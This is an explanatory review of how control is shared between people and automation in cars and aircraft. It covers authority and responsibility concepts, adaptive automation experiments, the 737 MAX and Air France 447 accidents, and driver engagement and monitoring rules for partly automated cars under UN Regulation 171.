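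A small off-road vehicle from the University of Michigan project *Quantifying the benefits of haptic shared control* could suit this. A driver at a ground station steers it remotely with a motorised wheel and feels the automation's actions through that wheel. A second person on board acts as the automation, using another wheel, and could make a mistake on cue.

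## Who may take control and who decides

A driver who feels her car making a mistake can correct it only if the car lets her and she can steer better than it does. Frank Flemisch's group, which developed H-Mode for cars, uses four concepts to distinguish such conditions. The right-hand column applies them to a car approaching a stationary lorry.

| Concept | Meaning | Question about the car and the lorry |
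|---|---|---|
| Control | Influencing a situation so that it develops as one wants | Whose actions are moving the car? |
| Ability | Having the skill and the means, including time, to perceive, choose and act | Who could still avoid the lorry? |
| Authority | Permission to act | Who may brake or steer, and who may override the other? |
| Responsibility | Having a duty beforehand and answering for the result afterwards | Who has to avoid the lorry, and who gets the blame for hitting it? |

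The group's main rule for designers compares the share of a task that each concept covers:

$$\text{responsibility} \le \text{authority} \le \text{ability}$$

Nobody should be responsible for more of a task than they have the authority to control, or have the authority to control more than they are able to. For example, a small child crossing a busy road with a parent judges traffic badly, so the child has little say in when to cross and gets none of the blame if something goes wrong. A car can't take blame either, so its share of the responsibility falls on the people who developed it. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues later related these concepts to autonomy and accountability in *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*.

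### When the four do not match

Suppose a car steers itself into an icy bend, starts to slide and hands control to the driver. She now has authority and, in most countries, responsibility. She may be good at handling skids, but she lacks the ability here because she has only one of the three seconds she needs. In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) warn against blaming people in her position merely because they had all the authority.

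The reverse happens when a car's radar detects the lorry in time for its computer to stop the car, but the designers have only allowed the computer to sound a warning. If the driver is looking at her phone, the car hits the lorry.

A machine can also have more authority than ability. In 2009, a faulty track circuit in Washington's Metro stopped detecting a slow-moving train, so the automatic control system ordered that train to stop but kept sending speed commands to the train behind it. The two collided, and nine people died. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes this accident in a review of adaptive automation.

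The review also covers Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in the same year. The airspeed sensors failed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand. They had full authority over the aircraft, but according to the accident report they probably never understood that they had lost only their airspeed readings. All 228 people on board died. In Flemisch's scheme this is also a lack of ability, since ability includes perceiving the situation. Better displays and training might have helped these pilots, whereas the driver in the skid needed more time.

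Trouble also arises when person and machine each act as if the other is in control, because then nobody steers. They may also both try to steer and push against each other, which is annoying but usually less dangerous. Airline pilots guard against both problems by saying "I take control" and waiting for the answer "You have it". HAVEit, a European project in which Flemisch's group tested automated cars and lorries, used a similar exchange in which the automation withdrew only after a clear sign that the driver had taken over, such as force on the steering wheel.

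### Permission to change the division

Authority to steer is different from authority to decide who steers. In HAVEit, the driver could choose among three degrees of automation, and the vehicle could normally only suggest a change. It could hand control back if it reached the limits of its sensors or if the driver became drowsy or distracted. It could take control for emergency braking, or if the driver ignored a series of increasingly urgent alarms. The driver could override the vehicle even during emergency braking. The law at the time required this, although the designers knew the driver might be too slow to use that authority well.

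HAVEit was mostly adaptable, because the driver usually changed how control was divided, and adaptive in the few cases where the vehicle did. An adaptive system needs a trigger for such changes. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* lists critical events, the operator's performance, her physiology, models of her thinking, and combinations of these. A ship's computer might take over routine identification of aircraft when a missile appears, when the operator starts missing contacts, or when her heart rate suggests overload.

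The case for adaptive automation is that people most need help when they are too busy to ask for it, or unable to, like a pilot who has fainted. But the machine may misjudge the operator's state, and she may not expect or notice the change. A review by USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, stresses the need to keep pilots aware of the situation during such handoffs. With adaptable automation, the operator makes each change herself, so she knows about it and can take account of plans that the computer has no information about. But she has to manage the automation on top of her other work.

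Miller and Parasuraman, in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, argue for adaptable automation modelled on how people delegate to each other. A manager can tell an assistant "get me to Los Angeles on Monday", or can specify the airline, the hotel and the hire car. Either instruction works if the two share an understanding of what the trip involves. Miller and Parasuraman compare this shared understanding to a sports team's playbook, in which a short call starts a sequence that everyone knows.

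Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, specifies what the operator hands over: a task, some resources, and a degree of authority over each. The assistant may be free to choose the flights but have to ask before spending more than $100. Authority ranges over seven grades, from none to full. In one of them, the person makes the plan and the machine only criticises it. The grade can differ between parts of the same job, as when an operator sends a drone to photograph a target:

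| Part of the job | Authority the operator gives the machine |
|---|---|
| Get a drone into the air | Make a plan and wait for approval |
| Fly to the target | Full authority |
| Photograph the target | Recommend only |
| Withdraw the drone | Act, then report |

Delegation meets Miller's own objection that a single level can't describe work that varies. It also makes the operator think about authority before the flight, when she has time. But it doesn't help much in an emergency nobody planned for, and Miller acknowledges that an operator who keeps the right to override may use it too late or destabilise the system. Miller and Parasuraman built a prototype for planning drone missions, which shows that delegation can work but not that it beats adaptive automation.

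### Experiments on flexible automation

In 2012 Jürgen Sauer and colleagues compared automation adjusted by the user with automation adjusted by the computer. They had 36 people run a simulated process plant, both in quiet conditions and in loud noise. One group could change the level of automation themselves. The computer changed it for the other two groups, in response to events for one and in response to the participants' performance for the other.

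None of the three arrangements clearly produced better performance. People who set the level themselves managed the plant more actively and felt more confident. Those whose automation responded to their performance reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety, perhaps because they took each intervention as a sign that they were doing badly. With about a dozen people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in performance. Still, adaptable automation is usually easier to build because it doesn't require the computer to estimate the operator's state, which gives it a slight advantage when performance is similar.

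Giving operators more choice doesn't always help. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues let people choose how much information an automated adviser gave about its reasoning. More information made people better at deciding when to follow the advice, but they did no better when they chose the amount than when it was fixed.

In *Teaming With Technology*, Johnson (2025) tried to answer the wider question by combining 35 studies from 2000 to 2025. The effects below are differences, in standard deviations, between flexible automation and a comparison condition. Positive numbers favour flexible automation.

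| Outcome | Mean effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Trust | 0.40 | Described only as wider |

These would be useful gains, but the analysis is too weak to rely on. Johnson doesn't list the 35 studies, so nobody can check the selection or repeat the calculation. Johnson also promises statistics on how much the studies' results varied but omits them, cites some studies that are missing from the references, and gives the wrong title and journal for a well-known experiment by Kaber and Endsley. All three intervals extend exactly 0.25 on either side of the mean, which would be unlikely if different numbers of studies had measured each outcome.

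Even if its arithmetic were perfect, the analysis couldn't show whether the person or the machine should change the division of work, because it groups adaptive and adaptable systems together and compares them with a mixture of fixed automation and manual work. Flexible systems could do better just because some people in the comparison had no automation. Johnson also found almost no evidence on whether people keep their skills. Only two studies tested manual work afterwards, and one found no difference while the other found a slight decline.

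### Keeping the decision to fire

An operator can hand over most of a task and keep only its last step. Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, tested this with 12 pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots had to follow a flight path, correct any lights and gauges that went out of range, and find ground targets and destroy them with the right weapon. They always did the first two jobs by hand, but the third was done with no automation, partial automation or full automation. With partial automation, the computer found and identified the target and the pilot released the weapon. With full automation, the computer also released the weapon.

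Pilots who kept the decision to fire responded to the lights and gauges in 3.28 seconds on average, compared with 3.81 seconds when the computer fired. Hancock takes this as support for leaving weapon release to the pilot. But they followed the flight path more accurately when the computer fired, and the statistical evidence for that difference is about as strong. Neither kind of automation reliably changed the response to lights and gauges compared with working by hand. (Hancock prints average path errors of 1.19 by hand and 1.37 with automation while describing automation as better, so the two numbers are probably the wrong way round.)

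The slower responses may also have come from an extra memory task rather than from authority. In full automation, pilots had to remember how many targets the computer had destroyed correctly, because Hancock had told them he would ask. They did this well, and only one failed to report the error that Hancock had planted at the end.

Hancock expected full automation to feel more demanding because pilots would be responsible for a weapon they didn't control, but their workload ratings showed no difference. Each automated run lasted only six minutes and put no real person at risk, so the experiment is weak evidence of how that responsibility would feel in combat. A half-second delay in noticing a gauge also matters little in deciding whether a computer may fire a weapon. The better argument for leaving the decision to the pilot is the rule that nobody should be held responsible for something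 they aren't allowed to control.

### The argument over final authority

Many aviation specialists hold that "the human must have final authority over the automation". People answer for the result, so they need the power to affect it. They may also notice something the designers did not anticipate. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic similarly required drivers to have their vehicles under control "in all circumstances".

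Toshiyuki Inagaki's reply is that authority is useless to someone who has no time to exercise it. With Sheridan, he works through a car whose computer detects that the vehicle ahead is braking hard and that the driver isn't responding. Let *a* be the probability that the computer recognises the danger, *b* the probability that it recognises the driver's inaction, and *r* the probability that she reacts to a warning in time. If the computer's two judgments fail independently, the chances of preventing the accident are

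$$P_{\text{warning}} = a\,b\,r, \qquad P_{\text{braking}} = a\,b$$

Since *r* can't exceed 1, automatic braking always prevents at least as many accidents as a warning. With *a* = 0.95, *b* = 0.99 and *r* = 0.7, a warning prevents 66 per cent of accidents and automatic braking prevents 94 per cent.

The formulas leave out how often the computer brakes when there is no danger, which Inagaki and Sheridan discuss separately. Suppose that a million situations include ten in which the danger is real and the driver is inattentive, and that the computer wrongly detects danger in one of every 10,000 safe situations. Automatic braking then prevents 2.8 more accidents than a warning but causes about 99 needless emergency stops, or 35 for each extra accident it prevents. This is acceptable only if few of the needless stops cause rear-end crashes and most just startle people. Whether a machine should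 have this authority therefore depends on its error rate as well as the driver's reaction time.

In their second example, a driver starts to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming up behind. The computer can respond in three ways.

| Response | If the driver is wrong | If the computer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Works if she heeds it | Annoys her |
| Soft protection: the wheel becomes stiffer | Works if she gives way | She can push through it |
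| Hard protection: the car ignores her steering | Works whether or not she agrees | She can't make a safe lane change |

The computer is more likely to be wrong about a lane change than about braking. It can easily tell whether a driver is pressing the brake, but it has to guess that she is about to change lanes, for instance from her glances at the mirror. Waiting improves the guess but leaves her less time to react to a warning, so late intervention works better if the machine acts by itself. The driver may also not notice a wrong guess, because she won't feel that the wheel has stiffened unless she is turning it.

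In simulator experiments by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, drivers readily accepted automatic braking. They were less willing to accept hard protection, although it prevented more accidents than warnings did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but resent one that stops them from doing what they want. The simulated computer never made a mistake, so drivers might have accepted both kinds of intervention less readily on a real road.

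Inagaki and Sheridan propose letting the machine take control and the person take it back. This is sensible for braking, because a driver can end a needless stop by pressing the accelerator. It offers less protection against a sudden wrong swerve by the machine, because a driver who had no time to act also has very little time to override it.

### Limits in the cockpit

Airbus and Boeing airliners differ in how much authority they leave the pilot. In modern Airbus aircraft, computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. In normal operation, they prevent the pilot from banking beyond 67 degrees, pulling more than 2.5 times the force of gravity, or raising the nose so far that the wings stall. With this hard protection, a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back without having to feel for the limit.

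The Boeing 777 has soft protection, which means that the control wheel pushes back beyond 35 degrees of bank but the pilot can overpower it. Supporters of this approach can point to the Boeing 747 that fell thousands of feet over the Pacific in 1985. Its crew pulled about five times the force of gravity, twice the limit that Airbus enforces. The manoeuvre damaged the tail, but they landed safely. A hard limit would have slowed that recovery, though limits on bank and stalling might have prevented the fall.

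Hard limits also depend on working sensors. When Air France 447, an Airbus, lost its airspeed readings, its computers switched to a mode without stall protection. A pilot then pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. It was right to withdraw authority from computers that no longer had reliable data, but this gave the pilots complete authority when they least understood the situation.

The best case for Inagaki's position is the automatic ground-collision avoidance system in the F-16 fighter. Its computer compares the aircraft's path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. In 2016 a trainee lost consciousness in a hard turn and dived towards the Arizona desert until the system recovered the aircraft. The US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. The system waits until almost the last moment, when a warning would be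 useless even to a conscious pilot. Because it waits so long, it rarely interferes with pilots who are flying low on purpose, and they can override it.

Pilots can have formal authority over an automated system but little practical control of it, as two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX showed. Boeing had added a system called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and on Lion Air flight 610 in 2018, that sensor was wrong. The pilots countered the system more than 20 times, but it started again a few seconds after each correction, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. Five months later, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after another false reading. The two accidents killed 346 people.

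The pilots nominally had final authority, because two switches in the cockpit cut power to the motor that moved the tail. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew didn't know what was pushing the nose down. A different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft the day before, used the switches and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also used the switches, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail back with the hand-operated wheel. They apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

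Inagaki's argument doesn't justify the original MCAS either. The pilots were conscious and trying to correct the aircraft, and the computer had far more authority than data from one sensor could justify. Boeing's revised version compares two sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the sensors indicate that the nose is too high, and it can't move the tail so far that the pilots can't counter it by pulling on the control column.

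## Keeping drivers engaged in partly automated cars

Most people who buy a partly automated car don't have an airline pilot's training or a co-pilot to help them. These cars have become a large public test of whether ordinary people can supervise a machine. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) cites a forecast that systems able to steer and control speed together would have 60 per cent of the American market by 2025.

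### What each SAE level asks of the driver

The J3016 standard, from the engineering society SAE, sorts cars into six levels of automation based on what the car does. The tasks left to the person in the driver's seat matter more to her.

| Level | What the car does | What the driver must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns, or steps in briefly in an emergency | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls its speed, but not both | Do the other half and supervise |
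| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Watch the road constantly and step in without any prompt |
| 3 | Drives by itself within set limits, and asks for help as it reaches them | Be ready to take over on request |
| 4 | Drives by itself within set limits, and brings itself to safety if it can't go on | Nothing within those limits |
| 5 | Drives by itself wherever a person could | Nothing |

With adaptive cruise control alone, our driver is at level 1. If the car also keeps itself in the lane, she is at level 2 and must still detect the stationary lorry herself. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) sets rules for level 2 systems in *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which acknowledges that such a system may not recognise every condition on the road and leaves the driver responsible throughout. At level 3 she may read or watch a film, and detecting the lorry is the car's job.

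Moving from level 2 to level 3 changes the driver's job from constant supervision to being ready to take over. But cars at the two levels can steer and brake identically for hours, so she cannot tell from the car's behaviour which job she has. The level 2 job is arguably harder, because it requires the kind of watching that Mackworth's volunteers could not keep up for more than half an hour.

### What drivers do at level 2

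Vasta and Biondi combined 41 studies that compared level 2 automation with manual driving, 19 on real roads and 22 in simulators, with a total of 1,482 participants. The table gives the differences in units of standard deviation. A positive number means the measure was higher with the automation on, and 0.5 counts as a medium-sized effect.

| Outcome | Mean difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
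| Mental workload | −0.04 | −0.15 to 0.08 |
| Looking away from the road | 0.51 | 0.29 to 0.73 |
| Other activities, all studies | 0.28 | 0.05 to 0.51 |
| Other activities, simulators only | 0.76 | 0.48 to 1.03 |
| Other activities, real roads only | 0.11 | −0.07 to 0.29 |

Drivers looked away from the road more with partial automation on, but on average their workload didn't fall, though this result depends on the measure. When drivers also had a second task, they rated manual driving as clearly more demanding than partly automated driving (by 0.58). Without a second task, they rated the two about equally. They responded slightly worse to a regular signal in tests with the automation on, but that need not mean a higher workload, since bored drivers whose minds have wandered also respond slowly.

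The result for gaze is the firmest of the three. It didn't differ reliably between simulators and roads. Vasta and Biondi found signs that studies without an effect had gone unpublished for workload and other activities, but not for gaze. The average for other activities also depends heavily on three groups of drivers in simulators, where picking up a phone put no one in danger.

Many of the drivers on real roads were new to the technology, so their behavior doesn't show that drivers in general behave well. In *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, Frank Mütze of the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, describes a study by Dunn and colleagues (Mütze, 2024). It found that drivers experienced with such systems were almost twice as likely to drive distracted with the system on as when driving by hand.

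The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, studied drivers as they got used to Volvo's level 2 system. According to *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. Vasta and Biondi list only ten drivers for this study, so the multiples are rough, but a one-hour simulator session could not have shown the trend.

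Looking away does no harm if the driver looks back at the right moments, but the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* suggests that level 2 automation still worsens drivers' response to hazards. They made their first relevant manoeuvre later than when driving by hand and came closer in time to a collision.

### Crashing with eyes on the road

An experiment at Volvo Cars shows why it isn't enough for drivers to look at the road. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had people supervise a car on a test track for half an hour while it followed another car at up to 70 kilometres per hour. A safety driver in the back seat played the part of the automation and drove very reliably. The experimenters told participants to supervise the car as they would in normal driving, and that it couldn't handle some things, such as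 objects in the lane. Anyone who looked away too long or too often got a reminder.

Then the car ahead swerved out of the lane. An inflatable car or a garbage bag stood about 60 metres further on, three seconds away. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning, and 21 of the 76 drivers (28 per cent) hit the object.

In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) reviewed the videos and found that all but one of the 76 drivers had kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Requiring some drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no visible difference, but the trust that drivers reported afterwards made a large difference.

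| Group | Drivers | Hit the object |
|---|---|---|
| Hands required on the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| Hands allowed off the wheel | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| High trust that the car would handle it | 46 | 21 (46%) |
| Medium trust | 4 | 0 |
| Low trust | 26 | 0 |

Most of the drivers noticed the object before the last moment. It had come briefly into view about 11 seconds before they reached it, as the cars came over a crest, and half the drivers had visibly reacted with more than seven seconds left. They waited for the car to act, and nearly all those who crashed said afterwards that they had expected it to. About half of them never steered, a third never touched the wheel, and none braked.

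The trust figures warrant some caution because drivers gave them after the event, when those who had hit the garbage bag had a reason to say they trusted the car. The comparison of hands-on and hands-off driving is also imprecise. The groups were so small that a hands-on rule could still lower or raise the crash rate by 15 percentage points. Such a rule might also help more in other emergencies, such as when a car suddenly steers the wrong way. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an experiment by Llaneras and colleagues in which the car silently drifted out of its lane. Drivers stepped in more successfully if the system made them hold the wheel after they had ignored reminders to look up.

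### Having time to act

The drivers on the test track could have avoided the object, as 55 of them did. On a motorway, someone with perfect judgment may not get the chance. Suppose our driver's level 2 car is travelling at 30 metres per second when the lorry appears 100 metres ahead. If she brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{30^2}{2 \times 8} \approx 56 \text{ metres}$$

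to stop. That leaves 44 metres, or about 1.5 seconds, in which to see the lorry, realise that the car won't brake, and press the pedal. A two-second glance at her phone can use up all of it.

Swerving gives her more time if the next lane is free. At a sideways acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the car moves two metres across in about 0.9 seconds, so in principle she could start when the lorry is only 27 metres away, though a real car takes a little longer to begin turning. In the Volvo experiment, half the low-trust drivers had begun to steer by 1.9 seconds before they reached the object, but half the high-trust drivers did not begin until 1.1 seconds before it or later, which left those who still avoided it almost no margin.

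By the same braking calculation, drivers on the track had about 1.9 seconds to react after the car ahead moved away. Most of the crashes there happened because drivers didn't understand that they had to act. A camera that tracks a driver's eyes can detect when she is looking at the phone, but it can't detect whether she is looking at the lorry and waiting for the car to brake.

### Taking over on request

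Level 3 deals with both problems by having the car alert the driver before she must take over. She doesn't have to guess whether to intervene, and may have five or ten seconds instead of three. But she may be holding a laptop when the alert comes, which would make it harder to take over in time.

*Overall Effects of Non-Driving Related Activities' Characteristics on Takeover Performance* (Shi and Bengler, 2022) combines results from experiments on how such activities affect the time people need to take over. The delays are again in standard deviations.

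| What the driver was doing | Compared with | Studies | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| An active task | Only monitoring | 12 | 0.66 |
| A task she had to put down | A task that left her hands free | 11 | 0.63 |
| A task she had to look at | A task she didn't | 9 | 0.33 |
| A task mentally unlike driving | A task mentally closer to driving | 22 | 0.10 |

If takeover times vary between drivers with a standard deviation of one second, having to put something down adds about 0.6 seconds, or 19 metres at motorway speed. That matters little when the driver has ten seconds' notice, but more when she has five. It is also the easiest delay to prevent through design. A car could show films on a built-in screen that goes blank when the driver must take over, or at least provide somewhere to drop a book.

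Shi and Bengler warn that experiments in which people only monitor the road will underestimate takeover times, since most people want automation so that they can do something else. They also stress that their results concern how quickly drivers take over, not how well. A driver can take the wheel at once and still steer into a car she hasn't noticed, and many of the experiments didn't systematically measure takeover quality.

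The car must also detect that it has reached its limits before it can issue a request to take over. If its sensors miss a lorry, it issues no request, and a driver watching a film is less prepared to react than one supervising the car at level 2.

### Steering that stays on when the driver helps

One way to keep drivers engaged at level 2 is to keep them physically involved. Some lane-centring systems stay on when the driver steers within the lane, which IIHS calls cooperative steering, while others switch off. The disagreement resembles the debate over whether to share control or trade it, but here manufacturers have already sold both designs to the public.

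Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, surveyed 1,260 owners who regularly used partial automation. The owners watched videos filmed from the driver's position and said what they would do. The Ford and Nissan systems were cooperative, meaning that they stayed on when the driver steered. The Tesla and General Motors systems stopped centring the car when the driver steered, and the General Motors system resumed by itself only after the driver had returned to the middle of the lane. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports how owners of cooperative systems differed from the other owners.

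| Situation | Would steer to one side of the lane | Would keep both hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 36% more likely | About the same |
| Passing a pickup and trailer that hug the lane line | 26% more likely | 40% less likely |
| Passing a pickup and trailer that have been weaving | 29% more likely | 48% less likely |

These differences are sizable and don't simply reflect which cars allow hands-free driving, because each group included one make that allowed it and one that didn't. But the survey measured what people said they would do, without testing how they responded to a real hazard. People who choose a Tesla may also differ from people who choose a Nissan in ways unrelated to steering.

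In the survey, most owners in every group, including those whose systems switched off, believed that theirs stayed on. This weakens the best argument for switching off, which is that it makes clear who is steering. A driver who wrongly believes that the system stays on might nudge the wheel to give a lorry more room, then relax without realising that the car has stopped steering.

When a car requires drivers to move the wheel to show that their hands are on it, they can also switch the automation off by accident. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one driver complained that this was hard to avoid with Autopilot.

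IIHS's *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road* recommends that the wheel give minimal feedback near the centre of the lane and more insistent support near the edge of the road or when the car drifts into an occupied lane. This resembles the adaptive steering guidance that Zwaan and colleagues tested in a simulator, and it has the same weakness when the driver swerves around something the sensors have missed.

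Regulation 171 permits either design. The driver's steering must take priority, and the system may stay on while she makes small corrections, such as steering around a pothole, but it doesn't have to. The regulation allows the force needed to override the system to be as high as 50 newtons. On a wheel with a radius of 18 centimetres, that is 9 newton metres, about eleven times the strongest pull that Griffiths and Gillespie allowed in their steering experiments. Most adults can manage that, but it is far more than the light touch that would encourage a driver to steer along with the system.

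### Checking hands and eyes

The older and more common remedy is to check on the driver and warn her. Before Regulation 171, the European rules covered only her hands. According to Mütze, some cars could be fooled with a weight on the wheel. The new regulation, in force since September 2024, also requires the car to monitor where she is looking. At speeds above 10 kilometres per hour, these are the longest delays it permits:

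| | Older rules | Regulation 171 |
|---|---|---|
| First warning with hands off the wheel | 15 seconds | 5 seconds, or 10 if the car can confirm that she is not looking away |
| Stronger warning | 15 seconds later | 10 seconds later |
| First warning with eyes off the road | None required | 5 seconds |
| Stronger warning | None required | 3 seconds later |
| If she never responds | The system switches off after a minute | The car starts its emergency response within 10 seconds of the first stronger warning, and comes to a stop |

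The rule in the last row is an improvement. Under the older rules, a car whose driver had fainted would eventually stop steering, leaving nobody in control.

Five seconds is still a long time to look away. At 30 metres per second, the car covers 150 metres in that time, so our driver could have hit the lorry before the first warning. Mütze cites a 2006 study of everyday driving in which glances of more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash, and he wanted a limit of 3.5 seconds or, better, two. Two seconds is easier to defend than five, although a shorter limit would produce more warnings, and drivers who get too many may start to ignore them.

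Victor and colleagues found that their reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel but didn't prevent the crashes. According to Regulation 171, a monitoring system "is currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement". At most, it can detect drivers who are plainly not looking, which is still worth doing because they have no chance of acting in time.

IIHS rated 14 level 2 systems and found that none met all its requirements, according to *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*. The Mercedes-Benz system had no camera facing the driver. BMW's didn't react when testers covered the camera or the driver's face. Ford's came closest to passing but didn't detect when the driver's hands were busy with something else.

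### Rules for cars that start manoeuvres themselves

While researchers were finding that drivers overestimate level 2 systems, regulators were preparing to let the systems do more. In June 2026, the countries that set the UN vehicle rules adopted another series of amendments to Regulation 171 (UNECE, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). Governments have six months from the official notification to object, so the amendments were not yet in force at the beginning of December.

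Under the new rules, a level 2 car may begin a manoeuvre such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. According to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), this is allowed with hands off the wheel on motorways and with hands on the wheel on all other roads, including city streets. The amendments also tighten driver monitoring and require manufacturers to report safety-critical events, as UNECE's *UN R171* (2026) sets out.

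On Sheridan's scale, such a car moves from about level 5, where it waits for approval, to level 6 or 7. The regulation calls for at least three seconds' notice of a manoeuvre where possible, as its 2024 text already did. Three seconds is enough for a driver who is following the traffic and already has a view on whether to overtake, but very little for one who has to check the mirror, find the car coming up behind and judge its speed before objecting. The driver is responsible in both cases, so the amendments are hard to reconcile with the rule that nobody should be responsible for more than they can control.

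ETSC objects that a driver who is looking at the road may be thinking about something else, as the Volvo experiment also suggests. It also points out that the European Union has no central agency that collects reports of crashes involving these systems and investigates them. In the United States, manufacturers have to report such crashes to the federal road safety agency.

Norway's delegates welcomed the better monitoring but also worried that hands-off driving and manoeuvres begun by the car would bring level 2 too close to automated driving. The same UN forum adopted a separate regulation for self-driving cars on 24 June 2026, described in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation requires manufacturers to show that their systems are safe. A level 2 car that overtakes by itself can seem much like a self-driving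 car to the driver, but its safety still depends on the driver.

In January 2026, China's delegates asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions of Regulation 171 were safe enough, and whether anyone had evaluated them before changing the regulation again. Norway asked much the same. According to UNECE's *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), the chair of the group drafting the amendments answered that each series of amendments added new uses and was not meant to correct safety problems in the last one. The chair of the parent committee said the committee would welcome safety data from any country that had it.
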